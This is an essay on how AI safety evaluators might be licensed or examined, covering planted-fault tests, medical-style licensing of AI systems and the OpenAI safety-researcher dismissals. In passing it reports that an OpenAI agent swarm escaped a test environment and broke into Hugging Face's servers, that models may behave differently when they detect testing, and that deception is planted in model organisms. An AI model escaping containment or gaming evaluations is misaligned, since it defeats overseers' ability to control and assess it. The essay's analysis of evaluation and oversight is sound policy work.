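AI safety has some rough equivalents of the slide. Researchers build "model organisms", AI models with a deliberate fault such as a tendency to deceive, so they know what an evaluator should find. Some ordinary evaluations also give results that another team can check. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model's biological risks, including whether it would refuse requests related to evading the screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. When OpenAI switched off the separate filters around the model, an early version rarely refused, but the updated version OpenAI then supplied refused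 every request.

This would make a good examination question. A candidate who tested only the finished product would miss the fault, and examiners could mark her down whatever their views on the future of AI.

A practical exam of this kind is feasible now, but it would cover only part of the work. Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, and examiners cannot set a question on a form of deception that nobody has learned to detect. Medicine had the same limit in 1910, when no board could test candidates on viruses that nobody could see, but in AI safety the undetectable faults may be the main reason for wanting evaluators.

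### How quickly would the training go out of date?

A student who began a four-year doctorate in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, would have finished around July 2026. That month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Her first-year courses are very unlikely to have taught her how to investigate such an incident.

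The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would increase 64-fold during a four-year degree and eightfold during a two-year master's. These figures measure AI performance, not how fast safety methods change, but evaluators' methods have to keep up with the systems they test.

Even routine measurements can go out of date. Standard tests limit how much computing power an AI agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that raising the limit changes how capable the agent appears and how fast AI seems to be advancing. An evaluator trained and examined on the usual limit could apply it correctly and still underestimate a dangerous ability.

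Other skills last much longer. The ability to design a controlled experiment, recognise a misleading statistic or think like an attacker will still be useful in 2035. Cihon and colleagues recommended in 2021 that AI certification should emphasise lasting criteria, such as training in ethics, and revise the technical ones as AI changes. They also cite research finding that certificates are more accurate when assessors check holders repeatedly and gather their own evidence.

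That advice would keep the training from dating quickly, but ethics training lasts partly because it has little to do with any particular system, so completing it doesn't show that someone can find a fault in one. Experimental design and security would be a better permanent core. A board could add a short practical test on current systems, with results that expire after a year or two. Expiry would suit an examination better than a degree, because a university can't easily take back a doctorate when its contents go out of date.

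### Is human judgement still scarce?

An entry standard may also certify people for work that AI can do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Researchers already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could try an idea, see the score and try again.

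Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues more broadly that licensing bodies certify a person's good judgement on the assumption that it is scarce. AI can now rank job applicants, suggest a diagnosis or draft an audit report at almost no cost. Clients still need a licensed person's signature, but they can no longer assume that the person did the thinking behind it. On this view, proof that someone has checked the work has become scarce, as have a reliable record of how it was produced and a good reason for the public to accept it.

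Lovén also points out that a licence can keep fees high after the cost of the work has fallen sharply. If an AI agent did most of a safety evaluation but the law still required a licensed evaluator to sign it, the evaluator could charge nearly as much as before for a few minutes' reading, which would fit the protection hypothesis very well.

Lovén's article is an opinion piece with no data of its own, and its claim that judgement has become abundant is too broad for AI safety. In the TASTE study, a model wrote all the proposals, many of them presumably convincing, but most models could not choose between them as experienced researchers did. Lovén's phrase is "competent-looking judgment", and judgement can look competent without being sound. AI can produce plausible safety research in any quantity, so people who can spot its flaws become more useful.

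Examiners can easily mark questions with measurable answers, but AI is often good at answering them. In the MATS test, the 24 applicants whom assessors flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, almost exactly the same as the top band. Judging research directions is harder for AI, but examiners disagree with one another on those questions.

One solution is to test how well candidates check an AI's work, since that is becoming more of the job. A board could give them an AI-written evaluation report, the model it evaluates and the raw results, and ask them to find errors that examiners had hidden in the report. Candidates could use any tools they liked.

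Lovén suggests several narrower credentials. One would certify a particular way of working with AI rather than the whole practitioner, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output she signed. Regulators could also audit the working process. A rating for one kind of test could expire when that test fell out of use, without ending anyone's career. Strict liability would encourage careful checking, but few individuals could pay for the damage a missed fault might cause, so their employers or insurers would have to pay.

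### Licensing AI systems like doctors

Some health researchers want to license the AI system itself. Eric Bressman and three co-authors proposed this in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025, and Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, published a detailed summary. American regulators treat medical AI as a device. This works for a program that does one job, such as classifying lung lesions, but works poorly for a general system that one company builds, another adapts and a third extends.

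Their scheme follows a doctor's career:

- An AI system would first pass tests of defined skills, like a medical student's board examinations.
- It would then work under supervision at an accredited health system, as a doctor does in residency.
- Its licence would state which tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence.
- Each hospital would decide how to use it within those limits, and could switch it off if results were poor.
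- The developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could order changes, put the system on probation or revoke its licence.

The supervising clinician and hospital would be liable for high-risk tasks, and the developer for tasks the system performed more independently. Bressman and his co-authors prefer a new federal board, supported by existing state and federal bodies.

The supervised period is the best part of the proposal, because it produces evidence from real patients before the system is widely used. The comparison with a doctor is weaker for examinations. A person who passes has usually learned skills that carry over to other cases, but an AI system may have seen similar questions in training, or may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Its developer can also change it much faster than a doctor changes after qualifying, so a yearly test could miss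 several versions.

Licensing the AI system would directly address what might cause harm, but someone competent and independent would still have to write the tests, run them and interpret the results. The scheme would therefore need the evaluators whose competence is in question, and it could greatly increase demand for them.

### A field with few independent examiners

Government statistics do not list AI safety as an occupation, so estimates of its size are rough. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers at organisations he could identify, roughly 600 of them in technical jobs. The field has probably grown since, but it is still tiny compared with the professions that set their own entry rules. The United States had about a hundred times as many doctors when the American Medical Association reorganised in 1901.

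The share of AI safety workers employed by the largest AI developers depends on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may belong to a safety team at one company and a product team at another. But any headcount would understate the developers' influence. They own the most capable models, so outsiders need their permission to test those models. They also train newcomers through programmes such as Anthropic's fellowship, and later hire many of them.

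A board drawn from the leading practitioners would therefore include many people who work, have worked or will work for an AI developer. If the board excluded them all, it would lose much of the field's knowledge of how advanced models work. But with them on the board, companies could shape the standard for the people who check their products, even without acting in bad faith. For example, an examiner from a large developer might set questions about the methods she uses at work, and candidates from that company would do well.

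Some AI safety bodies are independent of AI developers. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomes new alignment organisations such as Sequent partly because they are independent enough to raise the alarm if a leading developer does something dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated advanced models since November 2023 and doesn't sell any. A public institute of this kind could write and mark a practical test, and company staff could advise it without having a vote.

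An examining body's formal independence may still mean little if it depends on AI companies for access to their models. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. OpenAI acted on the report's main finding, which is a point in favour of the arrangement, but it also decided what SecureBio could see and when. An examining body that relied on the companies' goodwill to write its questions would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

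### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case shows what can happen when a safety researcher's duty to outsiders conflicts with an employer's rules.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

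The researchers dispute this account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team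 members*.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Details of a company's infrastructure could help an attacker, so OpenAI may have had a good reason for its rules. It also had an interest in controlling what an outside investigator learned about an embarrassing incident. It had given METR and Redwood Research six days of access, which critics thought was too little.

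Whistleblower law probably would not have helped. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that California protects employees who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect employees who go to private groups or the press, though he did not say that the firings were right. California's 2025 law on advanced AI added protections for some employees, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

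### Would a licence have protected them?

Even in older professions, a code of ethics protects employees less than it seems to. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a physician at a drug company objected to giving patients an experimental medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a company can break the law by dismissing someone for following a professional code. But it ruled against her because the Hippocratic oath contained no clear instruction that applied to her case.

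An Illinois lawyer's licence required him to report a danger but did not protect him from being fired. Roger Balla, the in-house lawyer of a company that distributed dialysis equipment, told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of some faulty units, and the company fired him. In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the state's supreme court refused to let him sue for retaliation, partly because his profession's rules already obliged him to report a danger to life.

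An AI safety licence with a vague promise to "put the public first" would therefore have done little for the three researchers. A useful rule would specify which dangers practitioners must report and to which public body, and would bar employers from punishing them for reporting. Legislators could give that protection to everyone who does AI safety work, licensed or not.

A licence could add a hearing before people who don't work for the company. A licensing board could examine the disputed material in private and decide whether sharing it was justified. But the company could use the same procedure against its former staff. If OpenAI had complained to a board that the three broke a duty of confidentiality, the three might have lost their right to work anywhere in the field as well as their jobs. That threat would be more serious if several board members came from large AI companies.

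### Four designs for one evaluator

Consider a security engineer who has spent eight years breaking into companies' computer systems at their request. She has a bachelor's degree, has never worked for an AI developer, and wants to test models at a small independent firm. Her prospects depend heavily on the kind of entry standard she meets. These are the likely effects of four designs, judging from the experience of other occupations:

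| Design | Competence | Supply of evaluators | Newcomers | Influence of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required doctorate | Better research skills, but knowledge of current systems ages | Falls sharply for years | Need about four years to qualify | Can outbid small firms for scarce graduates |
| Open examination | Rises if the test resembles the job | Falls by the number who fail or stay away | Can qualify within months | Depends on who writes the test and supplies the models |
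| Voluntary protected title | Rises a little if clients ask for it | Hardly changes | Can work without it | Can ignore the title or hire only its holders |
| Licence for organisations only | Rises if the regulator checks real work | Few individuals excluded, but small firms may close | Can join a licensed firm, but not easily start one | High if developers choose and pay the firm |

A required doctorate would keep the engineer out until about 2031. It would teach her to design experiments and write up results, and universities are less dependent on AI developers than most of her possible employers. But the supply of new entrants would fall sharply at first. A field of 1,100 people that grew by a tenth a year would need 110 newcomers in the first year, even if nobody left. That is about nine times the yearly intake that York's doctoral programme aims for. Shortages would hurt independent firms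 most, since the large developers could pay more for the few people who qualified. At a minimum, universities would have to give credit for experience, and any exemption for existing practitioners would have to expire.

An open examination would suit her much better. She could study in the evenings and prove her ability without knowing anyone in the field. The exam would be useful only if people who passed it tended to do the job well, because a test unrelated to quality just reduces the supply of evaluators. A public institute should therefore build the test by planting faults in openly available models, so that no developer's staff would have seen them before. Two examiners should mark each answer separately, and the institute should publish how often they disagreed. It should also give the test to respected evaluators before making it compulsory. If many of them failed, that would suggest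 a problem with either the test or the evaluators. A pass should expire after a year or two, but the retest would have to be short and cheap, or large employers would have another advantage.

With a voluntary protected title, the engineer could start work at once and earn the title later if clients wanted it. This option does the least damage if the standard turns out to be wrong, but it may achieve little, as the American software engineering examination did. Governments could create some demand by preferring title holders for their contracts. AI developers could make the title compulsory in practice by hiring only people who hold it, so the certifying body should accept experience from outside those companies and publish its methods. A second certifier would give people who disagreed with the first an alternative.

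A licence for organisations, as in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would require less of each individual. The engineer could join a licensed firm, learn from a statistician and a biologist, and contribute the skills she already has. A regulator could also test the whole team. American medical laboratories receive samples whose contents the tester knows, usually three times a year, and must report what they find. An AI regulator could similarly send licensed firms a model with hidden faults, preferably without telling them which job was the test. Because the regulator would know which faults it had hidden, it could judge the results even if experts disagreed about the best research.

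The main weakness of this design is that developers could still choose and pay their evaluators. A costly licence could also leave only a few large firms to choose from. Fees that rise with a firm's size would help, as would the common fund that Anthropic suggested, especially if a public body ran it and assigned the firms. The engineer would also need a protected way to report to the regulator if her own employer softened her findings to keep a client. AB 1405 protects only whistleblowers who work for the audit firm, but the person most likely to notice a fault may work for the developer.
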